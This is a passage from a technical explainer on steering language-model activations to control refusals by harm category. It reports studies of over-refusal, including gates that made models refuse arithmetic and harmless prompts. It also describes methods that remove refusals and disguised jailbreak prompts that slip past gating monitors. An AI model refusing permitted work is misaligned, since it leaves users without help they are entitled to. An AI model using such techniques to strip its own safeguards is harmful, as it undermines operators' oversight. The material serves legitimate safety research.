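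A steering test that used far fewer features supports the idea of a shared core better than the long lists do. Averaging the directions of the top ten features for a category gave a vector that raised refusal and over-refusal together, as the difference-of-means vector had. Vectors built from random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

Some features fall outside the core and appear in only one or a few lists. GPT-4 labelled them based on the prompts that activated them most. It described one from the hate speech set as writing harassment that ridicules its target, and one from the crime set as requests for criminal instructions. These labels are rough, since GPT-4 labelled the same feature as messages that harm the public in the combined data and as unsupported file types in a different set. Still, these specialised features are the most promising place to look for category-specific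 control. Joad and colleagues steered with each category's top ten features together, including the shared ones, so their results don't show what the specialised features would do alone.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found a similar result with a different method. It examined how safety fine-tuning shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B, and found one dominant direction that governs refusal, along with several smaller directions.

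### Directions that change the wording

The directions do differ in how they make a model refuse. Joad and colleagues steered on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the reasons given for refusing. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its own limits in every refusal. Along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the prompt as unclear. In one illustrative example, a prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady, and Gemma added that it was not a lawyer when steered along the direction for unqualified advice.

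For all four harm directions, however, the most common reason in all three models was safety or ethics, with a share of 72% to 100%. Wording distinguishes refusals of harmful requests from refusals of unanswerable ones, but it doesn't distinguish refusals about hate from refusals about crime, at least not at this level of detail.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, isolated the effect on wording by steering prompts that Gemma-2-9B already refuses. These were questions and requests about the model itself, such as to reveal its system prompt, which Gemma normally declines by describing itself as a language model. They added a direction computed from harmful and neutral prompts, then counted words and phrases such as "dangerous" and "illegal" in the answers. The count rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens at the highest steering strength, whereas random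 vectors of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80% throughout. When asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model declined, saying it could not provide information that might harm others.

Khindkar and Povarova report an angle of about 75 degrees between two refusal directions, one for harmful prompts and one for questions about the model. They found these directions by fitting a boundary between groups of prompts. For steering, they instead used a difference of means, which had a cosine of only 0.68 with the fitted direction for harmful prompts. The reported angle is therefore not the angle between the vectors they added.

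Khindkar and Povarova also tried the reverse, adding the self-reference direction to harmful prompts. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. They regard this as a much weaker effect and conclude that the two directions play different roles. That conclusion looks shaky. The increase is about a third as large as in the first experiment in absolute terms, but it is far larger in proportion (thirteenfold against fourfold), and the two counts use different word lists.

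These results rest on very little data. Ten prompts per category defined the directions, and another ten supplied each measurement of wording. The basic effect is probably real given the large contrast with the random vectors, and it also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separately controlling whether the model refuses each type of request. Khindkar and Povarova suppressed the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with questions about the model itself. Refusals of those questions fell from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Suppressing the features associated with harmful prompts was similarly selective. But when a language model judged the answers to the questions about the model, most of the change was from formal refusals to evasive replies, and only 10% of the answers were neither. The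 features were evidently somewhat specific, though much of that specificity again concerned the form of the refusal.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

Prompts that call for different kinds of refusal also differ in style and subject, which weakens comparisons between the refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model should say that it doesn't know if the person is invented, and decline for safety or privacy if the target is real and sensitive. The other two prompts are slightly altered versions of these, one for each, that the model can answer.

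Subtracting each answerable version from its partner gives one refusal direction for missing knowledge and one for safety. Across three models and a further-trained variant of each, the two directions had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most comparable figures from Joad and colleagues, who found 0.30 between general safety prompts and requests beyond the model's abilities. Matching the prompts probably explains part of the gap, and the choice of layer may explain some of it too, since Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agree most.

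They also split each direction, which has length 1, into a common part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow directly from the cosines, so they aren't separate evidence of the overlap.

A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their answerable versions was also right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts. One trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The safety direction apparently contains more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

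Son and colleagues call the process commit-then-specify. A shared signal in the early and middle layers commits the model to refusing, and the last few layers supply the reason. When they translated the final-layer directions into words, the part shared by the two directions favoured "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available. The steering results fit this description. Steering with either direction generally increased refusals of the answerable prompts (strongly in Llama, less in Gemma), and the parts specific to each direction changed the stated reason.

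If the description is right, it is hard to choose which layer to steer. Steering at a middle layer affects every kind of refusal because it acts on the commitment to refuse that they all share. The signals that distinguish one kind from another emerge mainly in the last layers, when whether the model will refuse is already largely determined. Son and colleagues suggest that selective control would have to target the later stage, but they didn't test this.

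### Subtracting the overlap

An engineer might instead try to keep a middle-layer direction and remove whatever it shares with the others. Suppose a is a unit vector for category A, b is a unit vector for category B, and the cosine between them is 0.5. Adding 2a to an activation raises its projection on a by 2. It also raises the projection on b:

2 × (a · b) = 2 × 0.5 = 1

Half of the push spills over into category B. Orthogonalisation, which Wang, Hu and colleagues applied to the false-refusal vector, removes the spillover. Rescaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

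a′ = (a − 0.5b) / √(1 − 0.5²) = (a − 0.5b) / 0.87

The projection of a′ on b is zero and its projection on a is 0.87, so pushing along a′ keeps most of the intended effect. A push of 2.31 along a′ moves the projection on a by the full 2.

Harm categories require larger pushes. In Gemma, the hate and crime directions have a cosine of 0.92, so removing their overlap leaves a corrected vector with a projection of only 0.40 on the original hate direction. Moving an activation by 2 along the hate direction then takes a push of about 5, most of which goes in a direction that neither category's average pointed in. Removing the overlap with crime, inappropriate topics and advice together lowers the projection to 0.34 and raises the push to nearly 6. Larger pushes cause the damage to fluency and accuracy that Taimeskhanov and colleagues described, so the model's output may degrade before the push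 is large enough to have the intended effect.

The same calculation extends to any number of categories. If G is the table of cosines between the directions, known as a Gram matrix, and t lists the desired change in each projection, then the amounts of each direction to add are

w = G⁻¹t

In the two-category example, t = (2, 0) gives w = (2.67, −1.33), which means adding 2.67 of a and subtracting 1.33 of b. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) applied this correction to four value dimensions in questions about climate. The correction improved steering in Llama-3.2-3B at all three layers compared. Steering these values differs from steering refusal, where the directions for different categories share a large component.

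### Why right angles are not enough

Even a perfect correction is guaranteed only at the layer where the engineer adds the vector, because later layers can mix the directions again. Suppose a feed-forward block two layers later adds 0.4 times the projection on a along b. A push that raises the projection on a by 2 and initially leaves b unchanged will then have raised the projection on b by 0.8 after that layer, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

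A second problem is that perpendicular directions can have the same effect in the first place. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that they often do. Its method starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step, so that adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, while a penalty limits unwanted changes in other answers. To find more than one such vector, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues search for a set of perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂, … for which every combination

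r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …  (with no λ below zero, and at least one above it)

also controls refusal. These combinations form a region called a concept cone. With two vectors the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is one corner of a three-dimensional space. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions. According to *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, the project's web page, larger models in the Qwen2.5 family appear to support cones with more dimensions than smaller ones.

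Every vector in a cone makes the model refuse more, even though some of these vectors are at right angles to each other. None of them is specific to one type of harm, because the search used harmful prompts of all kinds and rewarded refusal in general. So even if a hate direction and a violence direction were at right angles, both could still raise refusals for every type of harm.

This is why Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if intervening on one doesn't affect the model's representation of the other across the layers, even through nonlinear steps. The independent refusal directions mentioned earlier meet this condition, but no evidence links one of them to hate and another to crime. To test for category specificity, an engineer would also need to measure refusals of each category's requests while steering.

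In the same work, refusal directions were not all interchangeable. On XSTest, directions found by gradual adjustment made the model refuse more harmful requests than the difference of means did at any given level of over-refusal. Joad and colleagues compared directions computed from different prompts with the same simple averaging. The method used to compute a direction may matter more for selectivity than the category of prompts it comes from.

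### Evidence for separate control

The main evidence for separate directions comes from a model with special training. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been fine-tuned to produce a category-specific refusal token before it declines. They found separable directions in its residual stream that correspond to the refusal categories, and turned them into steering vectors.

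A probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, then determines for each request whether to steer towards or away from refusal. Alagharu and colleagues also learn a way to blend the category directions into a single intervention. They first rescale the activation space to have equal variance in every direction and make the category directions perpendicular, which keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating.

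Both versions reduced over-refusal and increased refusal of harmful requests across the benchmarks. The reported refusal rates include these:

| Benchmark | Requests the model should refuse | Requests it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.35% | 1.06% |
| WildJailbreak | 89.45% | 1.43% |
| CoCoNot | 96.1% | 1.58% |

The model also refused 99.42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 3.6% of the safe ones in XSTest. On OR-Bench, it refused 94.66% of the toxic requests but apparently also 77.1% of the hardest harmless ones. Apart from that last figure, it separated harmful from harmless requests far better than Joad and colleagues did with any of their steering.

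Much of the improvement could come from the probe. It reverses the push for requests it classifies as harmless, which moves the harmful and harmless groups apart, unlike a fixed push. An accurate probe would do this even with one general refusal direction. Comparing the category directions with a single direction under the same probe would show whether they contribute to the improvement. The benchmark scores above also pool many kinds of request, so they are evidence of selectivity but not of category specificity.

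It is also uncertain how much of the separation existed before the fine-tuning. Alagharu and colleagues attribute it to the training, and the way a transformer chooses tokens is a good reason to agree. It compares its final vector with a fixed direction for every token in the vocabulary, so a model that must produce one token before refusing hate and another before refusing crime needs measurably different final vectors for those requests. An ordinary chat model doesn't need to separate them this way, because it opens both refusals with the same few words.

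Son and colleagues provide a partial comparison with their matched prompts. They trained three models further, first on declining questions beyond the models' knowledge and then on safety refusals, without asking the models to name the type of refusal. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions fell slightly in all three models, for example from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama. Training on both kinds of refusal apparently does little to separate their directions if the model never has to label which kind it is giving.

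However, Joad and colleagues found stable differences between harm categories in ordinary models, so some separation exists without the special tokens. Alagharu and colleagues also report that their blended intervention works on other variants of the same architecture without additional training. If those variants never learned the refusal tokens, the fine-tuning may have sharpened a separation that already existed.

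A result from a much larger model suggests that one type of refusal can sometimes be adjusted without such training. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied Qwen3-Next-80B, an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model that refuses to discuss some politically sensitive topics. They used a language model to rate how likely each answer was to be a refusal, then computed a steering vector from these scores with a form of regression that discourages extreme values. Steering removed the political refusals. The model remained safe on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and its general performance stayed close to the original.

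This effect is specific to one category, and it appears in a model roughly nine times the size of the largest that Joad and colleagues tested. But it is probably an easier case than the studio's. A model avoids a political subject and declines to help with a weapon for quite different reasons, and refusal directions seem to depend on those reasons. Models refuse both hate and violence for safety reasons, so the directions for these two harms overlap far more. The result also concerns lowering refusal. An operator who wants to raise it for one category has to contend with the shared commitment to refuse that nearly every refusal direction strengthens.

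## Steering only when a request belongs to a chosen category

A game studio could use a refusal vector that affects every kind of harm, but apply it only when a request involves religious hatred, leaving requests for fight scenes unsteered. A test on the model's activations, called a gate, decides whether to steer.

With this arrangement, the vector only has to make the model refuse, which nearly every refusal direction does. The gate detects the topic and limits steering to the chosen category. Detecting a specific topic should be easier than finding a refusal direction specific to it, because a model has to represent what a request is about in order to answer it, but it refuses hate and violence in much the same way.

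### How CAST decides when to steer

Later work on gates usually compares itself with Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the method of Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It changes the steering formula to

x′ = x + g(x)αv

where g(x) is 1 if the request meets a condition and 0 otherwise. CAST needs two vectors. The behaviour vector v is a refusal direction, and the condition vector c represents the category.

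To compute c, an engineer collects prompts that belong to the category and prompts that don't, averages each prompt's activations over all its tokens, and subtracts the overall mean. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these averages vary most. If the averages differ more between the two groups than within them, this direction separates the groups.

The behaviour vector comes from other data. Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and compliant answers to make 10,000 contrasting pairs, and recorded the activations at those openings. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so v should reflect refusal more than any particular subject.

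For each new request, CAST computes the cosine between the activation x and its projection on c. The projection always lies along c, so this score equals the absolute value of the cosine between x and c. (In practice, CAST also passes the projection through tanh, which compresses large values.) The gate then compares the score with a threshold θ. Whether the category's prompts score above or below θ depends on the layer.

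A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and the side. It tries combinations within the first half of the model's layers and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that belong to the category, with recall, the share of the category's prompts that the gate flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compares weight edits against CAST as a baseline, likewise searches only the first 15 layers. The engineer still has to choose the steering layers and the strength α by hand.

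The layer that checks the condition comes before the layers that steer, so one forward pass can do both. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, CAST checks for harmful requests at layer 7 and adds v at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. The check runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds v for every token of the answer.

A gate lets steering treat two requests differently even when they have the same projection on the refusal direction. In the earlier three-dimensional example, that direction was r̂ = (0.707, 0, 0.707), and the toy model refused any request whose projection on it exceeded 2.12. Suppose the condition vector for hate is c = (0, 1, 0), a hateful request has the activation (1, 3, 1), and a request for a fight scene has (2, 1, 0). Both have a projection of 1.41 on r̂, so the model answers both, and adding the same multiple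 of r̂ to each could not make it refuse only one. But their scores on c are 0.90 and 0.45. With θ = 0.6, the gate turns on steering only for the hateful request. Steering with α = 2 raises that request's projection to 3.41, so the model refuses it and still writes the fight scene.

### Refusal rates with and without the gate

The first experiment used a single broad condition, harmfulness. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 harm categories, and contrasted them with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new ordinary ones:

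| Model | Harmful refused: unmodified | Always steered | Gated | Harmless refused: unmodified | Always steered | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
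| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

Constant steering made most of the models refuse nearly everything. With the gate, they kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts, while their refusal of harmless prompts fell nearly to its original rate. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B with only its developer's safety training refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

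The table also gives a rough estimate of the gate's accuracy, assuming the models refused the prompts that the gate missed at their original rate. By this estimate, the gate in Hermes 2 Pro caught about 81% of harmful prompts and fired on 1.5% of harmless ones, while in Zephyr it caught about 83% and fired on 7%. The harmless prompts were easy to recognise, though, because they were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, rather than requests that merely sound dangerous.

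### Rules for separate categories

To limit steering to narrower categories of request, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary instructions to be about hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or planning a crime, while keeping their sentence structure. For example, an instruction to write three adjectives describing a day became a request for three derogatory terms in the hate version and for three factors affecting digestion in the health version. The condition vector for each category contrasts its 700 training prompts with 3,500 from the other four categories and the ordinary instructions. The hate vector therefore has to distinguish hate from crime, as well as harmful requests from harmless ones.

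An operator can combine these conditions in rules. Under the rule "If hate or adult content, then refuse", g(x) is 1 when either score passes its own threshold. Each condition can have its own layer. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best layers were 7 for hate and sexual content, 4 for legal and health questions, and 3 for crime.

Reversing the comparison that triggers steering negates the condition, so the rule "if not health, then refuse" makes the assistant discuss only health. Such rules also blocked requests in four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware, because the gate only has to detect the allowed subject. They worked better when that subject differed clearly in meaning from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions did.

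A rule can also subtract v to reduce refusals in one category. Lee and colleagues rewrote a model's whole pattern of refusals by adding v under some conditions and subtracting it under others. However, the rules could conflict, which weakened the intended refusals. The studio might have this problem with a violent scene that also contains religious abuse.

These experiments are more direct evidence of category specificity than the comparisons of refusal directions, because they measured each category separately. But the test prompts came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, so a gate could partly be responding to GPT-4o's writing style. The method for counting refusals was also crude. An answer counted as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any listed word or phrase, including "harm" and "illegal", so a helpful answer to a legal or medical question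 could easily be counted as a refusal.

### Gates that fire on arithmetic

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) later reported that three models equipped with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. Without steering, they had scored 44–67% on one set and 79–96% on the other. The researchers attribute the drop to CAST's gate classifying mathematics as malicious.

Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, saw the same fault in one of three newer models. With CAST, accuracy on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems fell from 84.7% to 24.7% in Gemma3-4B. It fell only from 91.3% to 87.0% in Qwen3-8B, and hardly at all in Phi4-mini. In one example, the gated model refused to calculate how many grams of potato chips would fit within a daily calorie target. A gate trained on short everyday instructions may treat long word problems as unusual. Whatever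 the cause, an operator has to test a gate on the kinds of harmless request the model will receive.

Luo and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is poorly suited to detecting harmful requests because it mixes information from earlier layers and tokens. Their gate, FGAS, instead uses the outputs of the feed-forward part of one layer. It averages these outputs over the prompt's tokens and keeps only the few directions along which the training prompts vary most. In this smaller space, it computes the request's cosine similarity to the average harmful prompt and to the average harmless prompt. The gate turns on steering if the first similarity exceeds the second by at least a set threshold.

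FGAS was tested against five ways of disguising harmful requests. "Resisted" is the share of these attacks that got a refusal or a safe answer. "Utility" is the average of scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Resisted: unmodified | CAST | FGAS | Utility: unmodified | CAST | FGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | 66.4% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 83.3% | 74.8% | 81.2% |
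| Gemma3-4B | 44.0% | 98.6% | 97.4% | 82.9% | 60.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 92.2% | 98.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% | 87.4% |

The two gates stopped attacks about equally well, except in Qwen3-8B, but FGAS did much less damage to harmless requests. FGAS performed worse when it used residual-stream activations instead of feed-forward outputs, with everything else unchanged, so the choice of signal seems to matter. FGAS only separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An engineer could build the same kind of gate to separate hateful prompts from all others, but would have to test whether it works as well.

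### Safer answers without a refusal

A refusal can be a problem in a game because it makes the character sound like a chatbot. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) describe a character in a crime-themed game who must be able to discuss crime but avoid certain kinds of content. Their method, SafeSteer, moves the answer towards safe content on the same subject. For example, when asked for insults for a pale person, a steered model suggested telling them to get some sunlight.

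SafeSteer computes a vector for each harm category by subtracting the mean activation on unsafe text in that category from the mean on safe text. The activations come from the attention part of a layer and are averaged over all tokens. During generation, SafeSteer adds the vector at the same layer, usually layer 14 of 32.

An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), compared ways of building these vectors. The plain version uses all the examples. A pruned version discards the half of the safe–unsafe pairs with the smallest differences, and it led to fewer unsafe answers than the plain version in both models tested. A guided version has GPT-4 judge whether each of the model's own answers is safe, then sorts the activations by that judgment.

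The results for hateful content in Llama-3-8B show how much the construction affects text quality. NVIDIA's reward model, which was trained on human preferences, scored helpfulness and coherence from roughly 0 to 4.

| Test set and vector | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA, plain, safe questions on the same topics | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 |
| CatQA, plain, ordinary instructions as safe text | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
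| BeaverTails, plain | 61.3% → 2.9% | 0.52 → 0.44 | 2.34 → 2.01 |
| BeaverTails, guided | 61.3% → 3.3% | 0.48 → 0.76 | 2.29 → 2.39 |

The zero in the first row is a poor result because much of the steered text had become incoherent. Ordinary instructions worked better as safe text than questions on the same topics, and are easier to collect. The effect also depended heavily on the model. In Llama-2-7B, the vector from the first row reduced unsafe answers only from 80% to 65%. The BeaverTails figures deserve more weight because CatQA has only 50 questions per category, and the researchers used it both to compute the vectors and to test them.

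Ghosh and colleagues tested SafeSteer on Llama-2-7B-chat, which already had extensive safety training, using pruned vectors taken from the same model. The steered model gave unsafe answers to 2% of hateful prompts and 2.7% of prompts about organised crime, compared with 9.5% and 20.8% under a more complex steering method. Helpfulness rose slightly on the hateful prompts (from 3.29 to 3.46) and fell slightly on the crime prompts (from 3.30 to 3.03). However, the paper lists a multiplier of 0.5 for the quality scores and −0.5 for the safety scores, so the two sets of scores may not come from the same setting.

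Ghosh and colleagues don't consider SafeSteer reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Its typical failures include fictional storytelling, which is most of the studio's work.

SafeSteer also has no gate. Its experiments steer each test set with the matching vector, so in practice something else would have to identify the category first. The reported tests also don't show whether a vector for one category, such as hate, changes answers about another, such as violence.

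### Matching the push to the request

CAST either steers at full strength or does nothing. Other methods adjust the steering to each request. For example, the probe of Alagharu and colleagues can reverse the steering's direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) computes a separate strength for every token, which lets an engineer see which words caused the steering.

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, has the most thorough tests of this group. It replaces the fixed vector with one computed from the activation:

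x′ = x + αMPx

To find the matrix P, the researchers collect activations from many harmless prompts and look for directions in which these activations are close to zero, known as their null space. P keeps only the part of the new request's activation x that lies in those directions. For a harmless request, Px is close to zero, so the request receives almost no push.

The matrix M turns what remains into a refusal. The researchers choose M by least squares, a standard way of fitting a formula to data, so that MPx is as close as possible to the refusal vector r for a set of malicious prompts. A penalty on large values in M keeps it from fitting those prompts too closely.

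In the toy example, the harmful mean was (3, 1, 2), the harmless mean was (1, 1, 0), and r was (2, 0, 2). Suppose the third number is zero for every harmless request. P then keeps only the third number, which reduces the harmful mean to (0, 0, 2), and M can turn that into r. The average harmful request therefore gets the full push of (2, 0, 2), while the average harmless request gets none. A request at (1, 2, 1) gets half the push, (1, 0, 1). Real harmless activations are rarely exactly zero in any direction, so the researchers treat the directions in which they vary least as if they were zero.

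Sheng and colleagues used seven attacks to disguise 100 harmful questions, and measured over-refusal with the safe prompts in XSTest:

| Model | Attacks resisted: unmodified | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Safe prompts answered: unmodified | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 71.6% | 95.6% |
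| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 82.0% | 6.0% | 79.2% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of the fixed vector and lost at most three points on the safe prompts. Math accuracy changed by at most three points in any model. However, Luo and colleagues object that the method depends on knowing the attacks in advance and often does much worse on new ones.

In an independent test on ordinary harmful prompts, AlphaSteer had a smaller benefit, raising Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses from 72.4% to 77.1% (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*).

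The same work introduces CAM-Steer, which makes a graded adjustment for each harm category. For category k, it compares the request's activation, scaled to length 1, with the average unsafe and safe examples:

mₖ = (similarity to unsafe average) − (similarity to safe average)

It converts mₖ into a risk score between 0 and 1, using thresholds set for each category on separate examples. The scores determine how much of each category's safety vector goes into the mixture and how far to rotate the activation towards that mixture. Rotation preserves the activation's length, which should avoid the extreme values that a large addition can produce.

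CAM-Steer raised the share of safe responses to 92.7%, compared with 87.1% for a conventional steering method without a gate, 81.8% for SafeSteer and 69.1% for CAST. The researchers gave SafeSteer the true category of every prompt, which is an unusual advantage. It still reduced the share of safe responses to sexual prompts from 88.5% to 75.5%, so the problem was in its vectors rather than in recognizing categories.

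Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested prompts that combine two to five kinds of harm, such as a privacy violation used for financial fraud. CAM-Steer had the highest overall score in all three models. Other methods made modest gains. In Qwen3-8B, the unmodified model responded safely to 83.3% of these prompts, compared with 85.4% for CAST and 87.3% for SafeSteer. All these prompts are harmful, so a method that strengthened every kind of refusal would also do well, and the test doesn't show whether a high risk score for hate would leave the studio's fight scenes unaffected.

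With AlphaSteer, an engineer could try to protect acceptable fight scenes by including them among the harmless prompts used to compute P and fitting M only on hateful requests. The method would then try not to steer the model on violent requests. How well this worked would depend on whether hateful requests differ from violent ones in directions where the fight scenes' activations are close to zero.

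### When few requests belong to the category

A gate can perform well on test prompts and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose 1% of the requests to the studio's model are hateful, and the gate catches 90% of those but also fires on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests:

| | Hateful | Other |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,900 |
| Gate fires | 90 | 495 |

The software steers 585 requests, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are hateful. In general, if p is the share of requests in the category, t the share of those that the gate catches and f the share of other requests on which it fires, then the share of steered requests that belong to the category is

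pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and other prompts, the same gate would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. On the studio's traffic, its F1 falls to 0.26. For half of the steered requests there to be hateful, the gate could fire on only about 0.9% of non-hateful requests. Lee and colleagues choose their threshold on balanced training data, so an operator should repeat the threshold search with the mix of requests the model will actually receive.

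The accuracy estimated earlier for CAST gives similar results. If 1% of requests were harmful, about 35% of the requests CAST steered in Hermes 2 Pro would be harmful, and about 11% in Zephyr.

When the gate is wrong, the harm depends on how strongly the model is steered. Constant steering made Hermes 2 Pro refuse 91.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the studio's model would wrongly refuse about 454 of the 495 requests, or 4.6% of everything that isn't hateful. Weaker steering or a SafeSteer vector would do less harm, because the user might still get a usable answer.

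Mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested CAST, AlphaSteer and two other steering methods on harmless prompts that resemble specific harmful ones. Some prompts copied the structure of a harmful request, and others reused its key terms in an innocent context. Steering sometimes made models refuse far more of these prompts, while scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The studio's false alarms would therefore probably involve scenes about religious conflict far more often than requests for item descriptions.

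### When the gate misses a disguised request

If the gate doesn't fire, the model handles the request as it would have without steering. An operator who is adding refusals then loses the extra protection but keeps the model's original safety training. If a gate for reducing refusals misclassifies a hateful request as fictional violence, steering may remove a refusal the model would otherwise have given. The threshold for reducing refusals should therefore be stricter.

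Disguised requests got past CAST in tests by Sheng and colleagues. CAST raised the share of AutoDAN attacks, which use automatically generated stealthy prompts, that Llama-3.1-8B resisted only from 48% to 51%. The same fixed vector without a gate stopped all of these attacks, so the gate probably failed to activate.

A gate may miss the same harmful requests that its model misses, since it relies on the same activations. If disguising a request suppresses the model's harmfulness signal, as in the attacks that *HARC* studied, the gate and the model's own refusal may both fail. CAST checks only the prompt, so it can't respond if the answer becomes harmful.

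Steering every request avoids the risk of failing to detect a harmful one, but it also affects harmless requests. In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) added a refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B for the first few tokens of each answer. Refusal of disguised harmful prompts rose from 45.1% to 68.6%, and the overall share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 51.9% to 31.3%. Refusal of harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 7.1%, or about four more prompts out of 210. At this strength, steering still often failed on requests about chemical mixtures and other technical subjects with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

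### Fixed refusals and external classifiers

If the operator only wants the model to refuse whatever the gate flags, it would be simpler for the software to return a prewritten refusal. This would save computation, because the model wouldn't generate an answer, and it would avoid any risk of incoherent text. It would also refuse every flagged prompt, whereas constant steering left Danube 3 answering almost a quarter of harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues compared CAST with instructions in the prompt, so their results don't show whether steering improves on a prewritten refusal.

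Steering is more useful than a fixed message when the operator wants something other than a guaranteed refusal. With a moderate α, the model's own assessment of a request still affects whether it refuses. In the toy example, a push of 1 makes the model refuse a flagged request whose projection was 1.41 before steering, but not one whose projection was 0.5. The gate in effect lowers the refusal threshold within one category, so the model still answers some requests that were flagged by mistake. Steering can also reduce refusals or make an answer safer, which a fixed message can't do.

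The operator could also replace the gate with an external classifier, a separate model that labels the text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) notes that running such a model during generation can take a lot of computation, while a gate uses activations that the main model has already computed. Gates can also be more accurate. Zhao and colleagues' activation classifier recognised far more disguised requests than Llama Guard 3.

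An external classifier, however, doesn't need access to the main model's weights and can check answers as well as requests. It may also detect a disguised request that the main model misses. The operator can keep the classifier when changing models, whereas a gate needs a new search for each one. Useful thresholds for CAST, for example, were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr.

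An operator could use both, with the gate first because it takes little compute. In the base-rate example, only the 585 flagged requests would go to the external classifier. If that classifier also caught 90% of hateful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of others, and its mistakes were independent of the gate's, about 106 requests would remain flagged, 81 of them hateful. The share of flagged requests that were hateful would rise from 15% to 77%, but the system would miss 19 hateful requests instead of 10. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because both checks are likely to misclassify some of the same requests, such as a scene about religious conflict.

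## Adding and subtracting differences between fine-tuned weights

An engineer who can't run steering software can instead edit the model's weights once. The classic method is to add or subtract a task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned copy minus those of the original model.

### Adding, negating and combining task vectors

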